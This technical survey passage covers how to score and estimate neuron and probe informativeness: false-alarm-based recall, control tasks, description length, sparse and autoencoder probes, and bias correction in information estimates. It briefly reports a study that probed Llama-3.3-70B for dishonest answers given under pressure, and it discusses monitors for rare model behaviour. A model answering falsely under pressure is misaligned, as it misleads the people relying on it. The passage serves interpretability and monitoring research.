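A trained probe can have the same problem. A logistic regression trained on unit A at this base rate correctly estimates that the concept is present in 5.7% of inputs when the unit is on and in 0.04% when it is off. Both figures are below 50%, so the probe always answers "absent". The 50% cut-off discards the information in the probabilities. Researchers can avoid this by lowering the cut-off or by giving the rare class more weight in training. A paper that reports plain accuracy should also report the accuracy of always choosing the more common answer.

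### Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

An auditor who monitors a model for rare behaviour can usually tolerate only a limited number of false alarms. A more relevant score is therefore recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, often 1%. At that rate, the auditor sets the threshold so that 1% of contrast inputs exceed it, then measures the share of concept inputs that do. Like the ROC area, this score doesn't depend on the base rate, but the two can rank detectors very differently. The first row of the table describes a probe whose outputs form two bell curves 1.5 standard deviations apart.

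| Detector | ROC area | Recall at 1% false alarms | Recall at 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve probe | 0.856 | 20% | 1.3% |
| A | 0.795 | 60% | 0% |
| B | 0.556 | 1.7% | 0.02% |
| C | 0.505 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| D | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

The bell-curve probe has a higher ROC area than unit A but detects only a third as many concept inputs as A does at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The ROC area averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce too many false alarms for an auditor. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, A detects nothing, because no threshold can separate its correct activations from its false ones. At that rate, C detects nearly 50 times as many concept inputs as B.

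The fixed false-alarm rate should therefore match the intended use. If 1 input in 1,000 contains the concept, a rate of 1% limits precision to 9% even for a probe with perfect recall. Stricter rates need more data. With 300 contrast inputs, a rate of 1% allows three false alarms, so the threshold depends on a few unusual inputs.

Experiments with real probes show the same disagreement. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* compares balanced training with training on many extra negative examples and reports both scores. Besides spam, it tests for dishonesty in Llama-3.3-70B, using questions the model answered correctly when asked neutrally but falsely under pressure. The table shows how the extra negatives changed the average scores of the five best probes.

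| Test | Positive training examples | Change in ROC area | Change in recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

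In the fifth row, the extra negatives slightly raise the ROC area on text messages but lower recall, so a monitor would catch less spam even though the ROC area improves. The differences are small, and the researchers call the text-message results inconclusive. In another experiment, they doubled the number of positive examples by adding spam written by a language model. This raised the ROC area by only 0.026 but recall by 0.104, so the ROC area can also make a useful improvement look negligible.

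### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe's high accuracy can be hard to interpret, even on a well-chosen test. A large probe with plenty of training data might memorise, for example, which words are usually nouns. Its accuracy would then reflect what it learned in training more than how the network organises its activations. Researchers proposed several solutions to this problem in 2019 and 2020.

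Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

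A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones. It is unrelated to the class selectivity index, which compares a unit's average activations. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe's extra 0.1 points on real tags could easily come from memorisation. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy on real tags.

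Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify there.

This result also shows a weakness in the method, because the control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. The same kind of probe scored 71.2% on random tags with one layer and 65.2% with the other. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar objection. Its new kind of probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite.

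Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. If the activations reveal the labels through a simple pattern, the message can be short. In their online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. Both sides train the same probe on the blocks sent so far and use it to compress the next one:

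$$L = n_1\log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{block } b}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_j\mid x_j)}$$

Here K is the number of classes, n₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and B is the number of blocks. For input j, y_j is the label and x_j the activations, and q_{b−1} is the probability that a probe trained on all the blocks before b gives to that label. No probe has been trained before the first block, so each of its labels takes log₂ K bits. A probe that learns from few examples starts compressing the labels after only a few blocks, which keeps the total code length low. Voita and Titov also tested a variational code, which directly includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and its results agreed with those of the online code.

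They repeated the experiment with ELMo and random tags, using a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 represents each word without its context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

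At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the random tags have nearly twice the description length. At layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than 6 points, but the description length is more than five times as long for the random tags. Description length was also more stable than accuracy when Voita and Titov changed the size of the probe.

### Information in principle and information in use

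Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a probe should be simple. They argue that probing is a way to estimate the mutual information between a label T and the activations R, and that any probe gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - L_{\text{probe}}$$

H(T) is the entropy of the label, and L_probe is the probe's average log loss in bits. The bound is exact only if the probe gives the correct probabilities, so a probe with lower loss always gives a better estimate, however complex the probe is. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and activations that encode the answer. Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising many words.

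Their argument has the awkward consequence that a perfect probe of BERT, a language model from 2018, would measure a property of the language and reveal nothing about BERT. A network computes its activations from the input, so they cannot contain more information about a label than the input does. If every sentence produces different activations, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text.

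Pimentel and colleagues therefore compared BERT with fastText, a simpler set of word vectors that ignores context. They call the difference in mutual information the gain. For parts of speech in English, BERT's gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the label's entropy. The estimated gain was positive in only five of 11 languages. The true gain can't be negative, so the negative estimates show that even their large probes failed to extract all the information from limited data. They concluded that future work should define how easily a probe can extract information, which they did not attempt.

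Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed such a definition two months earlier. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a reader without the key can use none of it. Their measure therefore names the set 𝒱 of classifiers that the reader may use:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = \min_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big] \;-\; \min_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

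The first term is the lowest average loss that these classifiers can reach without seeing the activation X, and the second is the lowest they can reach with it. (Strictly, they may only approach these values.) If 𝒱 contains every possible classifier, the result is ordinary mutual information.

For unit D in a balanced sample, the usable information is 1 bit for an unrestricted classifier, 0.311 bits for a single threshold and zero for logistic regression. Processing the data can increase usable information, although it cannot increase ordinary mutual information. For example, replacing D's activation with its absolute value raises the information available to logistic regression from zero to 1 bit. A later layer of a network can likewise make a concept easier to read without adding information about it.

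This definition requires researchers to state which probes they allow, rather than argue about whether simple or complex ones are better in general. For a monitor that uses little compute, 𝒱 should be the classifiers the monitor could run, while a test of whether a model has encoded a secret in any form should allow much more powerful ones. Xu and colleagues also prove that, for suitably limited sets of classifiers, the estimate from a sample becomes reliable as the sample grows.

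*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses this measure together with a version for single inputs, which is negative when the classifier would have done better by ignoring the input. In a balanced sample, unit A provides 0.36 bits on average. Concept inputs that turn it on score +0.98 bits, while the 40% that don't score −0.80 bits. The single-input scores therefore identify which concept inputs the unit misses, which can't be seen from the average.

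### Probes on a few units

A sparse probe uses at most k units, which limits how much it can memorise and shows which units to examine. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained sparse probes for over 100 concepts on the neurons of seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Testing every set of k neurons takes far too long, so they first kept the neurons whose mean activation differed most between examples with and without the concept. They then chose the final set from these, either with an exact search for small k or by repeatedly training a probe and dropping the neurons with the smallest weights.

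A single neuron was often enough to detect a broad context, such as French text or Go code. Early layers tended to spread a concept over several neurons. For the phrase "social security", three neurons each responded to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed.

If a probe's accuracy is low with one unit and high with three, the layer may spread one concept over three units, or the concept may combine several others. For example, separate neurons for "alive", "female" and "soccer player" would together identify living female soccer players, without any unit dedicated to that combination. Sparse probes can also leave out important units. If two units carry the same information, the probe may use only one of them, because the other adds nothing.

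High accuracy with a single unit can also mislead. One neuron in Pythia-6.9B had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations by count. Most of the other activations were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly sampled contrast tokens to lower the score much.

Probe accuracy also depends on how the units are selected. Many studies rank them by the raw difference in means, which overlooks unit D and favours units with large activations. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* acknowledges this bias towards large activations for sparse-autoencoder latents. It cites earlier evidence that rescaling the latents before ranking them improves probes that use fewer than 32 latents but makes little difference to larger probes.

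### Do sparse autoencoders make better probes?

If sparse autoencoders isolate concepts, a probe should need only a few latents. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents each. For each concept, they selected the one, two or five latents with the largest difference in means and trained a linear probe on them. For all the autoencoders, these probes clearly beat probes on the same number of raw activations from the layer, which scored 0.65 in Gemma-2-2B. But the autoencoders' scores fell within a narrow range, so the test could hardly distinguish between designs or sizes.

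Single raw activations are a weak comparison, because a probe can use the whole layer. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on 16 or 128 autoencoder latents with five standard classifiers that used all of a layer's activations. They collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and used Gemma-2-9B's activations on the last token of each text. To imitate a practitioner, they picked the method with the best ROC area on validation data for each task and recorded its ROC area on the test data. They did this with and without the autoencoder probes among the options.

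With plenty of balanced data, the autoencoder probes were selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them as candidates slightly lowered the average test score. They also gave no overall advantage when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples or varied the share of positive examples between 5% and 95%. In a direct comparison with up to half of the training labels flipped at random, they did not outperform logistic regression overall.

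The result depends partly on pooling, which is how a probe combines information from several tokens. On 60 of the tasks, autoencoder probes that read only the last token beat the standard classifiers 2.2% of the time. Taking each latent's maximum over the whole text raised this to 19.6%. When Kantamneni and colleagues also added a probe that learns which tokens to attend to to the standard classifiers, the figure fell to 8.7%. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns against attributing all the conflicting results in this field to pooling, because the studies also differ in their models, latents, classifiers and baselines.

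Newer results give more reason for caution about high sparse-probing scores:

- *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) set core parts of some autoencoders to random values and left them untrained. With the single best latent for each concept, these reached an accuracy comparable to that of fully trained ones. Among tens of thousands of latents, a few will line up with almost any concept by chance.
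- *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built a set of directions without any training, from the matrix that Gemma 3-4B uses to turn its final activations into predictions of the next word. On four of SAEBench's eight probing datasets, it kept 92 to 100% of a trained autoencoder's accuracy above chance in the main comparison.
- *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced autoencoders that beat the available alternatives on SAEBench's probing test. On Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, the improvement was only marginal.

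A high sparse-probing score shows that some latent in the set predicts the concept. To attribute the score to the autoencoder's training, a researcher has to compare it with the score of an untrained set of the same size.

### Shortcuts and unfamiliar inputs

A probe may predict the label from something that only correlates with the concept. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, distinguishing ChatGPT's text from human text, a single latent had an area under the ROC curve of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The probes read only the last token, which in that dataset was more often a full stop in ChatGPT's texts and a space in human texts. An ordinary logistic regression probe, run on 2.8 million tokens of other text, was also most active on punctuation.

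Random-label controls don't catch this kind of error. A probe that reads the final full stop would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it would have high selectivity, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats as a sign that the activations encode the concept.

A better control targets the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether activations copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the answer in another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position, which left position as the only information the controls could use. All 50 real probes in the main comparison beat their controls,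 by an average of 0.284 in ROC area for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Wrong labels can distort the score in either direction. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but often differed from the labels of CoLA, a standard grammar dataset. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the disputed sentences, the latent matched the vote more often than a logistic regression on the whole layer did, although the two were about equally accurate overall.

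Test inputs usually come from the same source as the training inputs, so a high score is weak evidence that a probe will work on other kinds of input. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight tasks on altered data, for example after translation into another language, and the autoencoder probes often lost more accuracy than logistic regression on the whole layer. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with a ROC area of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. Removing apparently irrelevant latents from the probe for this task raised its ROC area on the French texts by just 0.024, so reliance on such latents explained little of the drop. When the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

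## Estimating the scores from finite samples

The scores for the four test units come from exact distributions, but a researcher has only a sample, in which the concept and contrast groups always differ a little by chance. Divergences can't be negative, so these chance differences never cancel out, and even a unit that carries no information gets a positive score from almost every sample. The ROC area, however, is correct on average because chance can move it above or below 0.5.

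### The size of the bias

A plug-in estimate puts the observed bin frequencies into the divergence formula as if they were the true probabilities. Suppose a unit behaves identically with and without the concept, its activations are spread evenly over 20 bins, and each group has 100 inputs. On average, each bin will hold five inputs from each group, but by chance some will hold seven from one and three from the other. The formula counts these chance imbalances as information about the concept.

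Entropy explains how large the effect is. A sample looks less even than the distribution it came from, so plug-in entropy is too low, by about (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits for K possible outcomes and N inputs. Mutual information is the entropy of the activation plus the entropy of the label, minus the entropy of the pair. With r bins and s classes, the pair has rs possible outcomes, so its entropy falls short by the most, and subtracting it makes the result too high:

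$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{(rs-1)-(r-1)-(s-1)}{2N\ln 2} = \frac{(r-1)(s-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) derives this result and checks it by simulation. For two independent yes/no variables and only 50 inputs, the average estimate was within about 5% of the predicted bias.

For 20 bins, two classes and 200 inputs, the bias is 19/(400 × 0.693), or about 0.07 bits. In a balanced sample, the JS divergence has the same bias, and its square root is a JS distance of about 0.26. Unit B, which carries some information, has an exact distance of only 0.085.

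| Inputs | JS divergence of an uninformative unit (bits) | JS distance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.069 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.0014 | 0.037 |
| 100,000 | 0.00014 | 0.012 |

Ten times as much data cuts the bias in the JS divergence tenfold, but the bias in the JS distance only about threefold. KL has a larger bias. With 100 inputs in each group, the same approximation gives 0.27 bits, four times the figure for JS, and there is roughly a one in nine chance that an empty contrast bin makes the estimate infinite. Estimates of the Wasserstein distance are also too high. They average about 0.18 for two samples of 100 from the same standard normal distribution, nearly as much as B's exact distance of 0.2.

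Averaging over a layer doesn't cancel the errors, because every unit's error has the same sign. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (Ince, Schultz and Panzeri, 2015) makes the same point about neurons. In one of its simulations, the bias became negligible once each stimulus had 32 trials for every possible response. For 20 bins and two groups, that would be 1,280 inputs, which still leaves a bias of 0.011 bits. That is not negligible for B, whose entire JS divergence is 0.0072 bits.

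Subtracting the predicted bias is the simplest correction. If all units have the same number of bins, it lowers every score equally and leaves the ranking alone. If they don't, uncorrected scores favour the units with more bins. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) uses the same correction in its work on ranking variables. Ince and colleagues advise against correcting when the only question is whether a unit is related to the concept at all, because most corrections add variance and so weaken the test. (Subtracting a constant adds none, but the test's threshold must then move by the same amount.)

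With enough data, no correction is needed. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports the plain plug-in estimate for most of its experiments because it had so many samples for each possible value. When samples are too few for the number of possible values, the simple correction isn't enough. In *Beyond Maximum Likelihood*, Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2014) worked with variables that take 200 values each, so the table for one pair has 40,000 cells. An algorithm for finding which variables are directly related needed about 25,000 samples with plug-in mutual information and about 5,000 with a better estimator. A unit with 20 bins and a yes/no label has a table of only 40 cells, so a researcher can usually collect more inputs instead of using a better estimator.

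### Bins, kernels and neighbours

The bias formula applies to bins that are already chosen, but choosing them is difficult for sparse-autoencoder latents, whose activations are mostly exact zeros with a long tail. For example, a latent might be active on 50 of 500 inputs with the concept and 10 of 500 without it, with most of its activations below 2 but one at 40. Knowing only whether the latent is active provides 0.022 bits of information about whether the concept is present.

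If one extreme input extends the range of activations from 0 to 40, dividing that range into 20 equal-width bins makes each bin 2 wide. Nearly all the nonzero activations then fall in the first bin with the zeros, which hides the difference between on and off and reduces the score almost to zero.

Equal-count bins are meant to hold 50 inputs each, but the 940 zeros are identical and can't be split between bins. Most bin edges therefore fall at zero, leaving only one or two bins for the active inputs. This preserves the on/off difference but discards most of the information in activation strength. Breaking ties at random is worse because it spreads the identical zeros over about 19 bins, which adds bias but no information.

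A kernel density estimate replaces each activation with a small bell curve and adds the curves together. Activations that are exactly zero have no finite density, so the height of the estimated spike at zero depends on the width of the curves. Wide curves blur the zeros into the weak activations, while narrow curves leave each large activation as an isolated bump that looks like perfect evidence for the group it came from.

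Nearest-neighbour estimators need no bins. For each input, the version for class labels finds the distance to the k-th closest activation in the same group, then counts the inputs from both groups within that distance. This method fails when many activations are tied. If k is 3 and a concept input has zero activation, its third neighbour is at distance zero, so the count includes all 940 inputs with zero activation. The estimator compares 3 with 940, as if almost none of those inputs had the concept, and the input contributes −7.5 bits instead of the correct −0.06.

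*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compared estimators on small classifiers and found five classifiers in which 23 to 78% of the 114 test inputs produced exactly the same activations in the last hidden layer. For four of them, the nearest-neighbour estimate was negative, which the paper reported as zero. One of these four classified 98.2% of test inputs correctly and had a binned estimate of 0.74 bits.

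Gao, Kannan and colleagues fixed the problem in *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures* (2017). When the k-th neighbour is at distance zero, their estimator replaces k with the number of inputs that share both the activation and the label. For the latent above, it compares 450 with 940 and gets the right answer. They proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows, under conditions that most real data meet. In their experiments, it was more accurate than binning or adding a little noise to break the ties. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) also adjusts k for ties at distances above zero, which would matter for activations rounded to a few values.

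A researcher can also treat zero as an outcome of its own. Whether the latent is on depends only on its activation, so the mutual information splits exactly into two parts:

$$I(x;c) = I(\text{on/off};\,c) + P(\text{on})\; I(x;c \mid \text{on})$$

The first part needs only a four-cell table. The second uses only the active inputs and can be estimated with any method for continuous data. With five equal-count bins for the 60 active inputs, the latent has six possible outcomes and the total bias is about 0.004 bits, compared with 0.014 for 20 bins. *Density estimation with atoms, and functional estimation for mixed discrete-continuous data* (2025) develops the same idea as a general wrapper for existing estimators.

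Even without zeros, the choice of estimator can change a result. Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, tested the mutual information gap, which is the difference in information about a factor between the two most informative units, divided by the factor's entropy. They simulated 20,000 inputs with six factors and six units, each unit a function of a single factor. They then made the functions increasingly curved but kept them monotonic, so each unit still determined its factor completely and a perfect estimator would have shown no change. Scores estimated by binning the activations generally declined. Scores from a nearest-neighbour estimator were more stable up to a curvature of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then declined gradually. Strong curvature crowds many activations into a few equal-width bins, which probably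 explains the difference. Equal-count bins wouldn't have this problem, because a monotonic curve leaves the order of the activations unchanged.

### Shuffled scores and rarely active cells

Many researchers estimate the bias by shuffling. They reassign the labels at random, which destroys any real relationship, recompute the score, and subtract the average shuffled score from the real one. This works for an uninformative unit but removes too much from a good one. Ince and colleagues give a more exact version of the bias formula that shows why:

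$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{\sum_c (R_c-1) - (R-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

R is the number of bins the unit can reach, and R_c is the number it can reach on inputs of class c. Suppose a unit can reach 20 bins overall, but only 12 on inputs with the concept and 12 on inputs without it. For 200 inputs, the score's bias is (11 + 11 − 19)/277, or 0.011 bits. Shuffling the labels mixes the two groups, so both can now reach all 20 bins, and the shuffled score averages about 0.069 bits. Subtracting that average from the original score would remove 0.058 bits of real information along with the bias.

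Sheintuch and colleagues studied this problem by recording the hippocampus of nine mice as they ran back and forth along a track. They used calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein brightens when a neuron fires. Each mouse had 16 sessions of 20 minutes. Place cells were active in fewer than 1% of the 50-millisecond time bins, with an average of about 27 active bins per session. They scored each cell with the Skaggs index.

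The index is biased upward, especially for the least active cells, and even shuffled data scored well above zero. The bias shrank as more of each session was included. A common remedy is to express each score as the number of standard deviations above the mean of its shuffled scores, but this didn't solve the problem. Shuffled scores vary less for active cells and long recordings, so the same tuning looks more significant there.

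To know the right answer, the team simulated cells with similar tuning and firing rates. Subtracting the shuffled score overcorrected badly, because real place cells fire in a few locations whereas shuffled spikes land everywhere. But for each cell, the ratio of the real score's bias to the shuffled score's bias stayed roughly constant as the recording got longer. Two sample sizes are therefore enough to estimate it. If S(t) is the ordinary score from a recording of length t, S₀(t) is the average shuffled score, t₂ is the full length and t₁ a shorter one, the corrected score is

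$$S_{\text{corrected}} = S(t_2) - S_0(t_2)\,\frac{S(t_1)-S(t_2)}{S_0(t_1)-S_0(t_2)}$$

For example, suppose a unit scores 0.060 bits on half the data and 0.045 on all of it, while its shuffled scores are 0.040 and 0.020. With the full data, the real score falls by 0.015 and the shuffled score by 0.020, so the ratio of the two drops is 0.75. The corrected score is 0.045 − 0.75 × 0.020 = 0.030 bits. Subtracting the whole shuffled score would give 0.025 bits.

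Their second method fits the curve a + b/(1 + ct) to the scores at many sample sizes t and uses a, the curve's value for unlimited data, as the estimate. An older curve, a + b/t + c/t², goes to infinity as recordings get shorter, but real scores stay finite. The table gives each method's average error for single cells, in bits per spike. For the recorded cells, the researchers joined six sessions into a two-hour recording, used its score as the reference, and applied the corrections to 20-minute samples.

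| Method | Simulated cells | Recorded cells |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | +0.26 | – |
| Subtract the shuffled score | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Older curve | +0.18 | +0.09 |
| Scaled shuffle correction | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| New curve | −0.05 | −0.04 |

The new methods remove the average error, but errors for single simulated cells still had a standard deviation of 0.27 bits per spike, about as much as the same cell's score varied between simulated recordings. The scaled correction came within 10% of the true average after less than six minutes of data, whereas plain subtraction had reached only 86% of that average after 20 minutes. On public recordings from the visual cortex of 94 mice, the two new methods again agreed closely.

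The correction also changed biological conclusions. With it, place cells with high peak firing rates were clearly more informative per spike than others, a difference that did not appear in the uncorrected scores. In short samples, only the corrected scores showed that the cells became more informative as the mice learned the track. The uncorrected index kept rising as the researchers divided the track into smaller bins, while the corrected one levelled off at about 32.

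Sparse-autoencoder latents probably have the same problem because they are similarly sparse, though Sheintuch and colleagues tested only neurons. Suppose a latent unrelated to the concept fires on 5 inputs in a balanced sample of 1,000. Chance alone will split those five unevenly between inputs with and without the concept, and the latent's Skaggs index will average 0.17 bits per activation. An equally irrelevant latent that fires on 500 inputs averages about 0.001. A ranking by information per activation would therefore place many latents that hardly ever fire near the top. Information per input is safer because five activations add little to an average over 1,000 inputs.

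### The ln N limit

Better estimators can reduce bias, but none can reliably establish a large KL divergence from a small sample without assumptions about the distributions. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider procedures that compute a lower bound on the KL divergence from a sample, where the bound must hold with high confidence for any distributions. They prove that with N contrast inputs, such a bound will almost never exceed ln N nats (log₂ N bits), even if the researcher knows the concept distribution P exactly.

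The proof compares Q with an altered contrast distribution, in which a fraction 1/N of the inputs comes from P. The altered density is at least P/N, so the ratio of P to it is at most N and the KL divergence is at most ln N. But a sample of N inputs from the altered distribution has at least a one in four chance of containing none of the added inputs, in which case it looks exactly like a sample from Q. A procedure that returned more than ln N for samples from Q would therefore overestimate the divergence too often for the altered distribution.

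With 10,000 contrast inputs the limit is 13.3 bits, far above unit A's 3.02. A variant of the same argument gives a much lower limit for unit C. If 1 contrast input in 10,000 also had an activation around 20, C's KL would be 0.05 bits instead of 2.80, but a sample of 10,000 would contain no such input 37% of the time. Without an assumption about the contrast distribution's tail, a sample of that size cannot support a score much above 0.05 bits.

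The limit on mutual information mentioned with the Wasserstein distance is 2 ln N + 5 nats for N inputs, or 18.5 bits for 50 inputs. It doesn't affect a single unit and a yes/no label, but similar limits matter for whole layers. The joint activations of thousands of units can easily have a KL divergence of 100 bits between two groups, and confirming that without further assumptions would take at least 2¹⁰⁰ contrast inputs. The same problem applies to measuring the information a layer carries about its input.

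The theorem also affects MINE, a popular alternative to binning that trains a small neural network to maximize a lower bound on mutual information. Julka and colleagues base their disentanglement score on it. McAllester and Stratos found an error in the published proof that MINE is accurate with a feasible number of samples. They accept that methods without guarantees can still be useful, and propose one that takes the difference between two estimated entropies.

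For a whole layer and a class label, the obstacle is the plug-in bias rather than the limit. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* grouped inputs by which of a network's neurons were on and measured the information between the group and the label. In some networks, the number of groups was more than 90% of the number of inputs, so almost every input was alone in its group and the group appeared to predict the label perfectly. The estimates were on average within 0.004 bits of the highest possible value. The first-order correction turned them into an impossible −2.5 bits, while three more sophisticated corrections lowered them by less than 0.07 bits. The scores also varied by only 0.002 bits between training runs, far less than in networks with few groups, so a stable score can still be badly biased.

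### A procedure for reporting a score

1. **Hold out data.** Choose the bins, smoothing constants and units on one part of the inputs, and compute the reported score on the rest. Tokens from the same text resemble one another, so each text should go entirely into one part.

2. **Shuffle the labels.** Recompute the score for 1,000 random reassignments. The p-value is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one, plus one, divided by 1,001. If the labels apply to whole texts, shuffle them between texts, since shuffling tokens would make chance differences look too small. For a unit that clearly separates the concept, use the scaled correction instead of subtracting the average shuffled score.

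3. **Compute a bootstrap interval.** Draw new samples of the same size, with replacement, from each group and recompute the score each time. The spread shows how much the score would vary between samples, but it doesn't reveal the bias. Resampling in fact adds the bias a second time, so an uninformative unit that scores 0.07 bits will average about 0.14 in its bootstrap samples. Nor can resampling produce rare activations that the original sample missed. With 100 concept inputs, there is a 37% chance that none comes from unit C's tail.

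4. **Plot the score against sample size.** Compute it on a quarter, half and all of the data, averaging over several random subsets. If it is still falling at the full size, collect more inputs or extrapolate. Comparisons between concepts or models should use equal numbers of inputs, and for sparse units similar numbers of activations.

5. **Correct for picking the best unit.** Among 10,000 uninformative units, about 500 will have a p-value below 0.05. With 20 bins and 200 inputs, the best of them will score about 0.19 bits, a JS distance of 0.43, although the average is 0.07. Dividing the 0.05 threshold by 10,000 would be valid, but reaching it would take about 200,000 shuffles. It is cheaper to apply each shuffle to all units at once and record only the highest score. The best real unit should beat 95% of these maxima. If units have different numbers of bins or very different activity,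 convert their scores to p-values first, because otherwise the units with the largest bias will set the maximum. The winner's own score is still inflated by the selection, so the figure to report is its score on the held-out inputs.

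## From unit scores to a score for a whole layer

Scoring every unit in a layer against every concept gives a table with one row per unit and one column per concept. To compare layers or networks, researchers usually reduce this table to one number. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) separates estimating the table from aggregating it. Any of the scores discussed so far can fill in the table. The aggregation determines which property of the layer the final number measures.

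A layer score could measure any of three properties from disentanglement research: modularity (one concept per unit), compactness (one unit per concept) and explicitness (the concepts can be recovered at all). A layer can have one property without the others. If a single unit responds to both French text and questions, and no other unit responds to either, the layer is compact but not modular. A layer with twenty identical units that respond only to French text is modular but not compact.

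Carbonneau and colleagues consider modularity more important in practice than compactness, because many concepts have several components. A speaker's voice, for example, includes pitch, speed and other components that nobody has fully listed, so one unit is unlikely to represent it. For an auditor, low modularity makes a unit's activation ambiguous, while low compactness only means watching several units for each concept.

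### Three scores from one table

The mutual information gap (MIG) fills the table with mutual information and averages the normalised gap between the two most informative units over all concepts:

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I_{(1)k}-I_{(2)k}}{H_k}$$

Here K is the number of concepts, H_k is the entropy of concept k, and I₍₁₎ₖ and I₍₂₎ₖ are the highest and second-highest values in concept k's column. The separated attribute predictability score (SAP) instead uses a measure of how well each unit alone predicts the concept, such as balanced accuracy, and takes the gap between the two highest values without dividing by the entropy.

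DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, its names for modularity, compactness and explicitness. It trains a predictor for each concept on all the units and fills the table with R_jk, the importance of unit j to the predictor for concept k. The predictor is usually a lasso (a linear regression that pushes many weights to exactly zero) or a collection of decision trees. With d units, the modularity of unit j and the compactness of concept k are

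$$D_j = 1+\sum_{k} p_{jk}\log_K p_{jk}, \qquad C_k = 1+\sum_{j} q_{jk}\log_d q_{jk}$$

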